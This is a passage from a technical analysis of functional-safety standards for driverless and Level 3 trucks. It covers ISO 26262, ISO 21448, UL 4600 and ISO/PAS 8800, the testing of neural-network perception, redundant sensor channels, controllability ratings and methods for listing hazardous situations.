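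The new limit leaves no margin, and on another night the camera may not detect an object until it is 50 metres away. Engineers therefore have to know how often late detection happens and decide what rate is acceptable. Under ISO 21448, which has no ASILs, they set an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum collision rate, and then gather evidence that the vehicle meets it.

With a driver on board, it is fairly easy to show by road tests that a system fails rarely enough. Werling and colleagues give one failure in 1,000 hours as a possible limit for a lane-keeping assistant, because the driver will correct nearly all failures. About 3,000 hours of road tests without a failure would show that the assistant meets this limit. Without a driver, the acceptable failure rate is far too low for road tests to confirm. For Level 3 and above, ISO 21448 suggests breaking the limit for the vehicle down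 into performance figures for its components, but Werling and colleagues find the standard vague about how to do so.

### ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600

ISO/TS 5083, the 2025 specification for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles including trucks, deals with the safety case as a whole. It replaced a technical report from 2020. Its final draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2024), starts with what the automated driving system is supposed to do and how much risk is acceptable, two questions that ISO 26262 leaves to others. Engineers derive the safety requirements from the answers, then move on to design, verification, validation and operation.

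The criterion for acceptable risk can be a principle, such as making the risk as low as reasonably practicable, instead of a number. One example solution combines a numerical criterion with a classification of incidents, much as the quantitative risk norm does.

Several chapters concern people and organisations outside the vehicle. The ISO draft has example solutions for training users, instructing first responders and organising a Level 4 transport service between two hubs. Many companies plan to use driverless trucks in this kind of service. In the van example, somebody at the hub has to make sure dried mud is not covering the camera when the truck leaves. A truck maker can design a sensor-cleaning system, but it also has to state what it expects of the hub's staff and get evidence that they do it.

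The specification exempts any ADS that was already in operation or under development when ISO published it. A company that began its driverless truck programme in 2022 therefore does not have to follow it.

UL 4600 is an American standard written specifically for safety cases. It originally dealt with autonomous vehicles in general, and its third edition added trucking (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). The engineering news site GlobalSpec reports that this edition includes examples specific to trucks. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) gives the scope as vehicles that drive with no human supervision, alone or in a platoon. That scope suits a Level 4 truck but not a Level 3 truck, whose safety partly depends on a person taking over. UL 4600 also covers people who maintain the vehicle or encounter it on the road.

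UL 4600 does not set an accident rate or prescribe a design. According to UL, it prescribes the topics that a safety case has to address. The developer makes a claim on each, presents evidence and argues why the evidence supports the claim. Part of a safety case for the truck in the example might look like this:

| Claim | Possible evidence | Most relevant document |
|---|---|---|
| The truck can still stop after any single brake fault | Fault injection on a test track, hardware failure rates | ISO 26262 |
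| The truck recognises stopped vehicles early enough for its speed and load | Measured detection distances by light, weather and type of vehicle | ISO 21448 |
| The camera software learned from enough unlit vehicles | Analysis of the training images | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Staff check the sensors before every trip | Inspection records and unannounced audits | ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600 |

Definitions of a safety case differ slightly. UL Standards & Engagement defines it as an argument that a product is safe for a particular application, while the ISO draft defines it as an argument that the vehicle "has been developed to achieve safety". A company could satisfy the ISO wording with good evidence about its development process but little about how the truck performs on the road. However, the draft also has a chapter on validation, with example solutions that include calculating collision rates.

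### Why trained neural networks fit the software rules badly

The software that recognises the van in the camera image is almost certainly a neural network. ISO 26262's rules for software are in *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), which remains current after a review in 2024. The rules suit a process in which engineers write down what each piece of software should do, program it, and test it against that description.

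Nobody writes such a description for a neural network. The network consists of layers of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's output matches the labels on a large set of images. Engineers can require the network as a whole to recognise stopped vehicles, but they cannot divide that requirement among its parts because they never assigned each part a job. Inspection does not help much either. A reviewer can read ordinary code line by line and spot a wrong comparison, but can tell little from a list of ten million weights about whether the network recognises vans.

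Test coverage also loses most of its value for neural networks. For safety-related code, testers measure the share of statements and branches their tests execute, because an untested branch may hide a mistake. A neural network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, so one picture of an empty road can execute almost all of the code. The tester still does not know how the network responds to a van.

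A neural network's errors are also statistical. Suppose a network misses 12 out of 10,000 test images of stopped vehicles. In ordinary software, a programmer would trace each miss to a mistake and correct it. With a network, engineers add similar images to the training data and train it again. The new version may recognise ten of the twelve but miss five that the old one recognised. Even if a version misses none, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than one in 3,300. That calculation assumes the 10,000 images are independent, but 10,000 consecutive frames from one night's drive may contain only a few dozen different vehicles.

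ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is ISO's first specification on AI safety for road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue more quickly than a full standard. It adapts the clauses of ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions in AI systems and extends ISO 21448 to cover their functional insufficiencies. One annex analyses the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, and another explains how to identify software units inside a neural network.

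The ISO specification shifts much of the attention from code to data and gives datasets their own life cycle, with requirements, a design, verification and a safety analysis. For a truck, one requirement could be that enough of the images are taken from cab height, because a network trained on images from cameras behind car windscreens will have had few examples of a van's roof seen from above. This example is not from the specification, which applies to trucks but has no chapter on them.

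ISO/PAS 8800 sets few firm requirements because, according to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too fast. It concentrates instead on principles for building an argument for each project, and leaves hazard analysis to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/TS 5083. Its users need a target error rate for the network, which it assumes someone has already derived from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle. Werling and colleagues object that the other standards do not explain how to derive this rate for Level 3 systems. ISO/PAS 8800 also recommends the same methods at every ASIL, so a network with an ASIL D requirement does not need stricter treatment than one with an ASIL A requirement.

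The problem extends beyond vehicles. According to a proposal for a new international standard, which BSI opened for comment, the existing general standards for functional safety do not cover AI comprehensively, and this makes it harder for industries to adopt it.

### Independent checkers and separate channels

Many developers let a complicated network drive and have a simpler component check it, so that they don't have to prove the network is always right. If the check fails, a fallback system stops the vehicle. Engineers call one version of this arrangement "doer/checker/fallback", and Werling and colleagues note that BMW's architecture strongly resembles it.

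The check can be short. It calculates the distance the vehicle needs to stop at its current speed and compares that with the distance to the nearest object in its lane. Engineers can specify and test it like any other program and develop it to the required ASIL. The software that plans a comfortable ride then has no safety requirement, because the check overrides it when it reacts too weakly.

A checker can brake for a van only if the van has been detected. In a simplified version of BMW's design, radar, camera and lidar each feed a separate channel that tracks objects and makes its own distance check. The car performs an emergency stop when at least two of the three channels request one, so an error in a single channel, such as missing a van or detecting an obstacle that isn't there, has no effect. All three channels track objects with neural networks, which the developers train on separate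 datasets to make it less likely that they fail together. The decision to brake therefore uses no machine learning itself, but it still depends on machine learning to detect objects.

Separate channels also reduce the amount of testing needed. Werling and colleagues imagine 1,000 encounters with pedestrians in which one sensor misses no pedestrians, another misses one and the third misses two. After allowing for the small sample, they estimate the sensors' miss rates at 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 11 in a million. Testing only whether the complete vehicle stops would take around 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, a hundred times the number of encounters needed to test the sensors separately.

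The channels are unlikely to be fully independent in practice. In the paper's main example, a higher speed goes with shorter detection distances in all three channels. Unless engineers include such shared influences in their model, the estimate will be too optimistic.

Under ISO 26262, all three channels keep the full ASIL, even though this redundancy stops a bug in one channel from reaching the brakes. Engineers could use ASIL decomposition to develop each channel to a lower ASIL only if each could fulfil the original requirement by itself, and a camera channel that sometimes misses a pedestrian cannot. Werling and colleagues suggest that a revised standard could accept a numerical analysis of how software faults and performance limits interact.

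### BMW's attempt at a single process

Werling and colleagues combined the standards in one development process. They make a single list of hazardous behaviours, whatever the cause. Unnecessary braking can result from a programming error, a flipped bit in memory or a misread image, but it endangers the following car in the same way, so the analysts assess it only once. Engineers then address the causes separately, using the methods of ISO 26262 for hardware and software faults and those of ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning. They measure the remaining performance limits and simulate their effect on the number of injuries.

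The paper's main example is a car stopped partly in the lane during a traffic jam. The vehicle ahead of the automated car steers round it, and the automated car suddenly has to react. If, for illustration, this happens once every 50 hours and one collision in ten is fatal, a system that never reacted would cause a death every 500 hours. To keep this scenario to one death in a billion hours, the system may fail in only one encounter out of two million.

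The HARA rates the same event S3, E2 and C3, which gives ASIL B. The ASIL determines how carefully the engineers have to develop the system, but they can't infer from it that the car has to react correctly 1,999,999 times out of two million.

Nobody can stage two million encounters on a test track, so the researchers simulated 100,000 from measured distributions. They recorded the distance at which each channel detected the obstacle, instead of counting a late detection as a complete failure, because late braking still makes a collision less severe. The first design would have caused 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per million hours in this scenario alone, compared with 0.15 for human drivers in the example across all scenarios.

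Lowering the system's top speed would have made it unavailable in too many jams. In the fleet data, drivers usually cut in like this when the next lane was congested, so the engineers brought the risk within the budget by limiting how much faster the car may go than the traffic beside it.

The framework supported the approval of a real product, so it is stronger evidence than a proposal on paper. But the BMW system drives a car in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, with a person behind the wheel who can take over. At 60 km/h the loaded truck in the van example would stop in 44 metres and miss the van. A motorway truck drives faster, often with no vehicle ahead to follow, and at Level 4 it has nobody to take over. Werling and colleagues report that the cars are operating within the expected norms, but they give no accident figures and are assessing their own method.

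Trucks would also worsen an inconsistency the researchers found between their method and ASILs. They compare the system with human drivers per hour of use, so the result does not depend on how many hours it drives in a year, whereas ASILs generally rise with annual use. A long-distance truck may drive 3,000 hours a year, compared with the 400 they assume for a car, so the two methods could disagree more about a truck.

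### The third edition of ISO 26262

ISO began revising ISO 26262 in October 2024 but is not merging it with the other documents. According to ISO's record for *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), a twelve-week ballot on the formal draft opened on 14 October 2026, so it should close in early January 2027. BSI, the British standards body, is taking comments until 7 December 2026 on Part 3, which contains the HARA. The revision changes Part 3's title from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level".

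The ballot came about a year ahead of Omnex's timetable. Ward had expected publication in the last quarter of 2027, and the early ballot makes that date plausible again. Many objections from the national bodies could still delay publication.

The draft's scope still covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they work when nothing is wrong. If a fault-free camera recognises an unlit van too late, that hazard would remain outside the third edition. The draft of the hardware part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2026), also keeps the evaluation of random hardware failures.

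Two planned changes to ISO 26262 matter for driverless trucks. UL Solutions' *What to Expect With Version 3 of ISO 26262*, from January 2024, predicted that the software part would keep its existing requirements but adapt them to machine learning, with new guidance on training data. It also predicted that the new edition would treat availability, the ability of a function to keep working, alongside safety. That would suit a truck that cannot simply switch off its steering after a fault. In the 2018 edition, availability appears mainly in the guidelines of Part 10.

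These plans were made before drafting began, and the committees may have changed them. In the summer of 2026, Omnex still listed three gaps to close: validating machine learning, measuring whether a set of scenarios is complete, and handing over between the system and a driver. The software part had received about 300 comments, more than any other part.

The companion documents are changing too. ISO began revising ISO/TS 5083 in December 2025, only months after publishing it, and BSI's *AUE/32/1*, the work list of the British committee for vehicle electronics, lists February 2027 as the start of drafting. ISO/PAS 8800 is to become a series of full standards. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* entered the work programme in October 2026 and will contain general requirements, while later parts will cover particular methods such as machine learning. Omnex does not expect a formal draft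 of the next ISO 21448 before the end of 2028. A company that starts a truck programme now will probably see all these documents replaced before the programme ends.

### Overlaps, gaps and convenient arguments

Companies that apply ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 separately have to analyse hazards twice and keep the results consistent. ISO 21448 deliberately distinguishes functional insufficiencies from faults because the two need different remedies. Werling and colleagues accept that the remedies differ but think much of the work is the same and that a single process is leaner and safer. Ward adds that the requirements of the related standards can conflict.

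The van example contains such a conflict. An engineer trying to prevent late detection would want the truck to brake on the radar echo alone. A colleague trying to prevent unwanted braking would object, because the truck would then brake hard for bridges and cars would run into it from behind. BMW's engineers faced the same choice. Their channels waited to confirm an object before requesting a stop, and this wait was the main reason for late braking in the simulation. The engineers kept the wait to avoid false alarms and reduced the speed difference instead. Two teams with separate hazard lists could each have met their own targets and still made the vehicle less safe.

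Two standards applied separately can also miss a danger. In winter, a film of road salt might cut the camera's range by a third. The functional safety team may exclude it because no electronic part has failed. The SOTIF team may assume that the functional safety team's camera self-test will detect it. Supporters of a wider safety case would argue that a claim about recognising stopped vehicles in time covers every cause of late recognition, including salt, and that someone has to provide the evidence. This works only if the safety case includes that claim. The prescribed topics of UL 4600 make an omission less likely but cannot rule it out.

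A harder objection to answer is that a company will write its argument to fit the conclusion. The developer chooses both the claims and the evidence, usually with a launch date in mind. On the 60-metre problem, it might argue that a truck meets an unlit vehicle in its lane only once in 20,000 hours. But at that rate, a hundred trucks each driving 3,000 hours a year would meet fifteen such vehicles annually.

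Following ISO 26262 strictly does not prevent this, since Ward finds a "tick box" mentality among its users as well. A written argument at least gives an independent assessor something specific to challenge, such as the figure of 20,000 hours. Evidence from operation can test the argument further. ISO/PAS 8800 includes periodic re-evaluation of the argument after release, and the BMW framework has a team working around the clock that examines every minimal risk manoeuvre in the fleet and can close a stretch of road to the system. If driverless trucks record the distance at which they recognise each stopped vehicle, engineers can discover any error in the 60-metre figure before it leads to a collision.

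## Who can prevent harm after a fault when nobody is driving

When a fault makes a driverless truck brake or swerve, the only people who can still prevent a crash are outside it, such as the driver of the car behind. Engineers disagree about whether a HARA should rely on them. Some give every driverless function the worst controllability rating, C3. Others give a better rating when surrounding road users have a fair chance of getting out of the way. At Level 3, engineers also disagree about whether to rely on the person in the cab.

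### Whose reactions count

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is compatible with the second view because it defines controllability as the ability to avoid harm through the timely reactions of "the persons involved". According to FAME's *Controllability* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, these people can include passengers and those near the vehicle. Shinde and colleagues quote a narrower wording that mentions only the driver, which makes the standard look less suited to driverless vehicles than it is.

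In practice, engineers built the concept of controllability around the driver. Monkhouse, a functional safety engineer at HORIBA MIRA, traces the automotive version to DRIVE, a group of European research projects in the early 1990s, in the thesis *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (2022). DRIVE had five levels of controllability, from "nuisance only" to "uncontrollable". A later project, CAST, simulated vehicle faults and found that the results correlated with ratings analysts had made beforehand at their desks. Monkhouse argues that expert judgement was good enough while cars changed slowly and the driver's controls stayed much the same for a century.

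Many existing safety mechanisms rely on the driver. In one of Monkhouse's examples, engineers require that a car never exceed the acceleration the driver demands by more than 1.5 metres per second squared for longer than a second, a limit based on how drivers are likely to respond. In another, a faulty air suspension switches itself off and warns the driver, who then has to allow for the changed handling. Monkhouse concludes that automation may invalidate the risk model and that controllability needs a precise definition. *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019) describes how a developer can overlook this problem when a component meets its old ASIL but the rating assumed a driver who is no longer there.

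*Functional Safety of Automated Driving Systems*, a 2017 chapter by Martin, Tschabuschnig, Watzenig and Olof Bridal of Volvo's truck business, gives the main argument for C3. Drivers who do not have to watch the road may be unable to control anything, which leads to C3 and, in the worst case, ASIL C or D. Martin and colleagues also expect automation to erode driving skills, so a fault that most drivers can handle today may become uncontrollable for people who rarely steer.

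Stolte and colleagues consider controllability generally very low at Levels 4 and 5 when passengers are aboard, but say it depends on the surrounding traffic when nobody is aboard, as in aFAS. A driverless freight truck is like aFAS because everyone it could hurt is outside the vehicle, and some of them can react.

### What the choice costs

For a hazardous event with severity S3 and exposure E4, changing the controllability class from C1 to C3 raises the safety goal from ASIL B to ASIL D. That cuts the target hardware failure rate by a factor of ten and calls for stricter software development methods.

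If the aFAS team had used C3 throughout, the goal of keeping the truck on the hard shoulder would have risen from ASIL B to ASIL D. The team had added a steering limiter so that any remaining drift would be slow enough for other drivers to avoid. Under a blanket C3, a slow drift gets the same controllability rating as a turn at full steering lock, so this benefit isn't counted. Engineers then have less reason to make faults milder, unless doing so also lowers the severity rating.

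But relying on other people can also produce ratings that are too low. In one row of the aFAS analysis, the truck follows the work vehicle too far to one side and sticks out into the right-hand lane of the motorway. The team rated a collision with a car S3, E4 and C0, which gives QM. They chose C0 because the warning board was on and the truck otherwise steered and braked as intended. Yet the project existed because drivers crash into protective vehicles that carry such boards. A rating of C1 would have made this hazard ASIL B.

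Another row shows how much the rating can depend on an onboard driver. If the truck accelerates by itself in a convoy on the way to the site, the driver brakes by instinct and has time to do so, so the team rated the event S3, E4 and C0, which gives QM. If the truck is driverless, the only person who could react is the driver ahead, who may not notice the truck closing in and may have nowhere to go. That suggests C3, which would raise the same fault from QM to ASIL D.

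### A driver 35 metres behind

Unwanted braking is different because the driver behind the truck is best placed to prevent the collision. In the two aFAS cases on the drive to the site, an accidental Safe Halt and full braking with working anti-lock control, the controllability ratings concern that driver, even though the truck also has a driver aboard. Both cases are rated S2 and E4. The accidental Safe Halt is ASIL B because it is rated C2, and full braking is ASIL C because it is rated C3.

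Stolte and colleagues justify both controllability ratings on the grounds that drivers on German motorways often speed or follow too closely. A calculation using the team's 35-metre gap, with both vehicles starting at 90 km/h, shows why the ratings could still differ. The analysis gives no figure for maximum braking, so the table uses an assumed value of 7 metres per second squared. The first two rows use the team's figures for the driver behind, and the last two vary the reaction time and braking.

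| Truck brakes at | Driver behind reacts after | Driver behind brakes at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 1.5 s | 6 m/s² | Gap never falls below about 21 m |
| 7 m/s² | 1.5 s | 6 m/s² | Hits the truck at about 39 km/h |
| 7 m/s² | 1.0 s | 6 m/s² | Stops less than 3 m behind the truck |
| 7 m/s² | 1.5 s | 5 m/s² | Hits the truck at about 51 km/h |

In the first case, the following vehicle is 6 metres per second faster than the truck when its driver starts to brake. It then slows more quickly than the truck, and their speeds are equal three seconds later. In the second case, the difference at that point is 10.5 metres per second, and it keeps growing until the truck stops. The driver behind can take up to 2.4 seconds to react to the milder fault, but only 1.1 seconds to react to the more severe one.

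These results illustrate the ratings but do not prove them, because they are based on one assumed driver and do not show what share of real drivers would avoid the harm. Engineers also cannot remove the problem by limiting every truck's braking to 4 metres per second squared, because a truck sometimes has to brake harder for traffic ahead.

Removing the driver from this truck would not change either rating, because neither is based on the driver's ability to prevent harm. Rating every fault in driverless trucks C3 would raise the milder fault from ASIL B to ASIL C, even though the same person would still have to react.

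### Giving credit for the truck's own backup

ISO 26262 currently defines controllability by people's reactions, so a backup computer cannot improve the rating. Shinde and colleagues want to record, alongside that rating, what the backup can do. They divide controllability into *transferability*, the ability to hand control to a backup system in time, and *predictability*, how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do. Each has four classes, from 0 (best) to 3 (worst).

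The combined rating starts from the transferability class. Predictability class P0 or P1 adds nothing, P2 adds one and P3 adds two, up to a maximum of C3. A truck with a reliable backup (T1) gets C1 if its behaviour is predictable (P0) and C3 if its behaviour is erratic (P3).

The transferability class has to reflect what the truck can do on the road, which may be less than it was designed to do. Suppose engineers claim T1 because the truck can pull onto the hard shoulder after a fault. On a long bridge without a shoulder, it can only stop in its lane, which corresponds to T2. With severity S3 and exposure E4, the combined rating would go from C1 to C2, raising the ASIL from B to C. Under the proposal, the company would have to qualify its claim, gather more evidence or exclude the bridge from the ODD. Engineers would gather that evidence by injecting faults and recording how long the truck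 took to detect each one, when the backup took over and where the truck stopped.

Predictability also depends on timing, because other people need to know what the truck will do before they must commit to a response. The driver 35 metres behind a truck braking at 7 metres per second squared has 1.1 seconds from the start of braking to do so. If a fault applies the brakes but delays the brake lights by half a second, the driver may lose almost half of that time. Shinde and colleagues propose checking whether the truck's signals match its motion, along with three other measures, and using the worst result to set the class.

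The main danger is counting the backup twice, first to lower the ASIL and then as the measure that meets the lower ASIL. A HARA is supposed to show how dangerous a fault would be without the item's own safety mechanisms, so that engineers know how good those mechanisms have to be. Shinde and colleagues forbid counting the backup this way unless the item definition includes its availability and the analysts can justify relying on it in the event they are rating.

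Shinde and colleagues are less clear about how the combined rating affects the ASIL. They call it supplementary evidence that leaves the normal procedure unchanged, but they also enter it in the controllability column of the ASIL table, where a better rating goes with a lower ASIL. The formula is also a convention. If a truck has an excellent backup (T0) but behaves unpredictably (P3), the formula gives C2, while an alternative they mention, which takes the worse of the two classes, gives C3. With S3 and E4, C2 results in ASIL C and C3 in ASIL D. They say that choosing a standard rule would require data on real hazardous events.

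### The person in the cab at Level 3

A Level 3 truck has someone aboard who can take over, but perhaps not soon enough. UN Regulation No. 157, the international rule for approving Level 3 lane-keeping systems, now covers trucks and buses as well as cars. It gives the user at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before the vehicle starts a minimal risk manoeuvre. At 80 km/h, a truck travels about 222 metres in ten seconds. After a severe failure, the vehicle may start the manoeuvre immediately.

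Professional drivers can react much faster. Lotz, Russwinkel and Wohlfarth (2020), in *Take-over expectation and criticality in Level 3 automated driving*, tested 27 of them in a Mercedes-Benz Actros on a German test track and analysed the results for 20. The truck drove itself at about 90 km/h on the straights, and the drivers could play a geography quiz on a tablet. Some takeover requests came with a ten-second countdown before a bend. Others required an immediate takeover, and for some of these the researchers also simulated a steering fault that turned the steering wheel by about 19 degrees and moved the truck sideways by an average of 21 centimetres.

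| Takeover request | Takeovers with hands off the wheel | Mean time to first reaction | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-second countdown | 67 | 1.22 s | 2.31 s |
| Immediate | 53 | 1.11 s | 2.31 s |
| Immediate, with simulated steering fault | 42 | 0.84 s | 1.58 s |

A "first reaction" meant pressing a pedal or applying a small force to the steering wheel. It did not mean that the driver had the truck under control, which the researchers could not judge because they could not measure the truck's path precisely enough. They suggest that drivers may have reacted faster to the simulated fault by instinct, because they felt the truck move.

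The conditions also favoured quick reactions. The drivers had practised seven takeovers and knew more would come. They could ignore the quiz, and no obstacles appeared in front of them. Lotz and colleagues, two of whom worked at Daimler Truck, think the times are most likely the fastest possible in these situations. They cite research on cars that found an average of 2.96 seconds for regaining control.

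Drivers who have stopped watching the road for longer may need more time to take over. In a simulator experiment on truck platoons, 22 professional drivers took over after monitoring the road, using a tablet or keeping their eyes closed. They took significantly longer after using the tablet or keeping their eyes closed than after monitoring the road, and their times varied widely. Most of the delay came from moving their hands to the wheel, for instance because they first had to put the tablet away. A thesis by Zhang (2021) examines how much takeovers in truck platoons vary between drivers and across repeated takeovers by the same driver.

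Even the fast reaction times from the test track leave the driver little time to correct a steering fault. If a truck 60 centimetres from the lane line drifts sideways at half a metre per second, it moves 42 centimetres in the mean reaction time of 0.84 seconds, and the driver still has to stop the drift. At the slowest time, 1.58 seconds, the truck is 19 centimetres into the next lane.

The test also had too few drivers to support a C2 controllability rating. Even if all 20 had kept the truck in its lane, the result would show with 95% confidence only that at least 86% of such drivers could do so, and C2 requires 90%. Counting all 42 takeovers with a simulated fault would not solve this, because the same drivers took part repeatedly.

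The user can still be credited with preventing harm from slower problems. Martin and colleagues describe an ADS that detects an error while it can still drive fully or almost fully, and determines that one more fault could make it unsafe. It prompts the user to take over and keeps driving in the meantime. If a truck loses one of two steering controllers, for example, the other can keep it in its lane for ten seconds or more while the user puts down a phone and looks at the road. If the steering motor suddenly turns the wheels by itself, the user has about a second to react. Giving both faults the same rating because they happen at Level 3 would be too strict for the first or too lenient for the second.

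### Measuring how often people avoid the harm

Controllability ratings still depend largely on opinion. In the University of York's *Controllability in a highly automated driving context* (2020), Monkhouse recalls "many lively debates" with colleagues about how likely a driver was to control a situation. For a driverless truck, the most useful evidence would be the share of surrounding road users who avoid a collision after each type of fault.

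Researchers already run similar tests with people inside the vehicle. *Lateral Controllability for Automated Driving* describes closed-track experiments at up to 110 km/h in a Jeep Cherokee with a simulated hands-free steering system. The experiments examined whether steering failures at Levels 2 and 3 are inherently uncontrollable or whether engineers can reasonably expect the driver to keep some control. A truck maker could instead use a driving simulator, placing each test driver behind or beside a simulated truck that brakes or drifts without warning. It would need at least 29 drivers to support C2, or 299 to support C1. The drivers should not know that the test concerns truck faults, or they will react too quickly.

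For braking faults, traffic measurements could replace some of this testing. If both vehicles start at speed *v*, the truck brakes at *a*, and the driver behind reacts after time *r* and brakes at a lower rate *b*, the driver can stop in time if the initial gap is larger than:

*vr* + *v*²/(2*b*) − *v*²/(2*a*)

With the values above, the required gap is 45 metres, 10 metres more than the aFAS team assumed. Engineers could measure gaps behind trucks on the planned route and combine them with reaction times from the simulator to estimate how many following drivers could stop in time. A result of 93% would justify C2 for that fault, but 85% would require C3. The engineers would need separate figures for rain and for following vehicles that brake poorly, since the table shows that a loaded truck behind might hit at 51 km/h instead of 39.

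Analysts must also decide whether a short gap to the vehicle behind belongs under exposure or controllability. The aFAS team rated exposure for the whole drive to the site and considered tailgating under controllability. Another team could define the situation as "a vehicle less than 45 metres behind". If a vehicle were that close for 8% of the truck's operating time, exposure would fall from E4 to E3. With S2 and C3, the hard-braking fault would then be ASIL B instead of ASIL C, although the road would be no safer. The two sides can use avoidance rates to settle the dispute only if they measure them for the same situation.

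## Whether dangerous situations can be listed completely

Engineers can argue about a hazardous event's rating only if the event is in the analysis. ISO 26262 therefore requires a systematic determination of hazardous events and a completeness review of the analysis.

Critics think dangerous situations can't be listed completely in open traffic. Hawkins writes in *1.1.3 Defining operating scenarios*, guidance published by the University of York, that public roads present too many operating scenarios for anyone to specify them all in detail. Defenders of hazard analysis can reply that they only need to identify every safety goal, and that many scenarios share a goal. The aFAS team, for example, derived 17 safety goals from 59 hazardous scenarios.

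Johansson, who later co-wrote the quantitative risk norm, proposed a test based on this idea, which Stolte and colleagues describe. Experts challenge each hazardous scenario and look for others that would require a new safety goal. If they find none, the list is probably complete. The aFAS team also checked the ASILs, since an overlooked scenario can fall under an existing goal and still require a higher one. But the test depends on what the experts think of, and several groups have looked for a more systematic method.

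### Combining functions, faults and scenes

In *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2016), Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues used a database to generate situations for the aFAS truck. They began with a skill graph, a diagram of what the truck must be able to do and how these abilities depend on one another. For example, picking out a relevant obstacle depends on perceiving objects and the edges of the hard shoulder. The graph describes abilities instead of parts, so engineers can draw it before designing the system.

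They then looked for malfunctions with an adapted hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. HAZOP analysts combine a component, a quantity and a guide word, such as a valve, its flow and "too much". The usual guide words did not suit driving, so the researchers wrote their own:

| Kind of ability | Guide words | Example of a malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | No, nonexistent, erroneous, too large, too small | The reported speed of an object is too small |
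| Planning | Not relevant, relevant object not considered, conflicting, physically not possible | The planned path needs a turn the truck cannot make |
| Action | Absent, wrong, unattended, too large, too small | The truck brakes too weakly |

This produced 37 malfunctions of 16 functions. The researchers described each scene by its road markings and edges, width, curvature, weather, traffic, objects on the shoulder and the truck's speed. Most of these had very few values; the weather, for instance, was either within the truck's design limits or outside them. The database then combined every malfunction with every scene in each of the four operating modes.

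| Operating mode | Combinations | Left after automatic filtering | Judged hazardous by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual Mode | 5,328 | 373 | 238 |
| Safe Halt | 5,328 | 344 | 105 |
| Follow Mode | 5,328 | 377 | 170 |
| Coupled Mode | 5,328 | 368 | 237 |
| Total | 21,312 | 1,462 | 750 |

Most of the filtering is uncontroversial because it removes combinations that cannot occur. For example, the truck cannot overlook an obstacle in a scene that has none, and it never drives itself at 80 km/h. The filter removed 93% of the combinations, but experts still had to judge 1,462 by hand.

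A filter that is harder to defend dropped every combination with more than one fault, or with a fault and a condition outside the design limits, because ISO 26262 considers single faults. The experts therefore never saw the combination of a camera fault and bad weather. In a dissertation on tool-supported hazard analysis, Kemmann concludes that ignoring multiple failures leads to insufficient safety goals. Allowing any two malfunctions at once would add 666 pairs to the 37 single malfunctions and bring the aFAS total to more than 400,000 combinations before filtering. Kemmann reports covering 100% of possible hazards, including multiple failures, with very little manual work. But a tool can only combine failures of functions that engineers have described to it, so the 100% does not include hazards from functions they forgot.

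The researchers deliberately kept their scenes coarse because detailed scenes are rarer and so get lower exposure ratings. A fault rated ASIL D in the scene "driving on a motorway" (E4) is rated only ASIL B in the scene "driving on a motorway at night, in rain, downhill, with an empty trailer", which might be under 1% of operating time (E2). An analyst who adds detail to find more hazards can therefore rate all of them too low.

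Many of the 750 hazardous events led to the same hazard with the same ASIL. Merging similar scenes would shorten the list, but Bagschik and colleagues note that it is difficult to prove that merging loses nothing. They offer no proof that their list is complete and know of no way to measure completeness.

### Listing what the vehicle does wrong

*Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues, 2020) avoids much of the duplication by leaving causes out at first. If a vehicle swerves into oncoming traffic, the danger is the same whether the lane detection, the path planner or the steering motor caused it. The method therefore starts from six deviations, in which the vehicle either fails to accelerate, brake or change direction when it should, or does one of these improperly.

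All 37 aFAS malfunctions fit into these six deviations. With the same scenes and modes, the number of combinations would fall from 21,312 to 3,456 before filtering. The method also covers dangerous behaviour that occurs without a fault, such as swerving because a working camera misread a marking. However, engineers must then work out which functions could cause each deviation, a link that the usual procedure provides automatically.

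The six deviations seem exhaustive for a car, which can only speed up, slow down or turn. A list for trucks also needs deviations for the trailer, because a tractor with a semi-trailer can fold at the coupling, or the trailer can swing into the next lane while the tractor stays in its own. Graubohm and colleagues had to consider something similar for their test vehicles, whose wheels could each turn by up to 90 degrees, so the vehicles could suddenly change direction without turning the body.

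### Trees and a function that keeps changing

Some of the researchers behind the quantitative risk norm had earlier tried to organise their search for dangerous situations and hazards with trees. One tree divides driving situations into ever narrower groups, and another does the same for hazards. In a tree for trucks, "motorway" might divide into level road, climbs and descents, and descents might divide into those with cool brakes and those with hot brakes. A reviewer can check at each fork whether the branches cover every possibility, which is easier than checking a table of 1,462 rows. The researchers then classified the hazardous events to find those that set the strictest requirements.

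They also changed the order of work. Engineers start the HARA with a rough description of the function, rather than a finished item definition, and revise it as the analysis proceeds. If the description covers only keeping the lane and distance, the engineers find a danger it does not address when they analyze the branch for descents with hot brakes. They add a rule that the truck must slow down before its brakes overheat. They then repeat the analysis, which now has to include a wrong estimate of brake temperature.

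The analysis can therefore reveal that the intended function is too narrow, which an ordinary HARA cannot do. But a reviewer can only check the branches included in the tree. A tree that divides situations by road, weather and traffic may cover all three completely and still omit brake temperature. Stolte and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the method had not yet been shown to work for vehicles with wider tasks, and its developers later concluded that it did not solve the problem of missed situations.

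### Starting from unsafe commands

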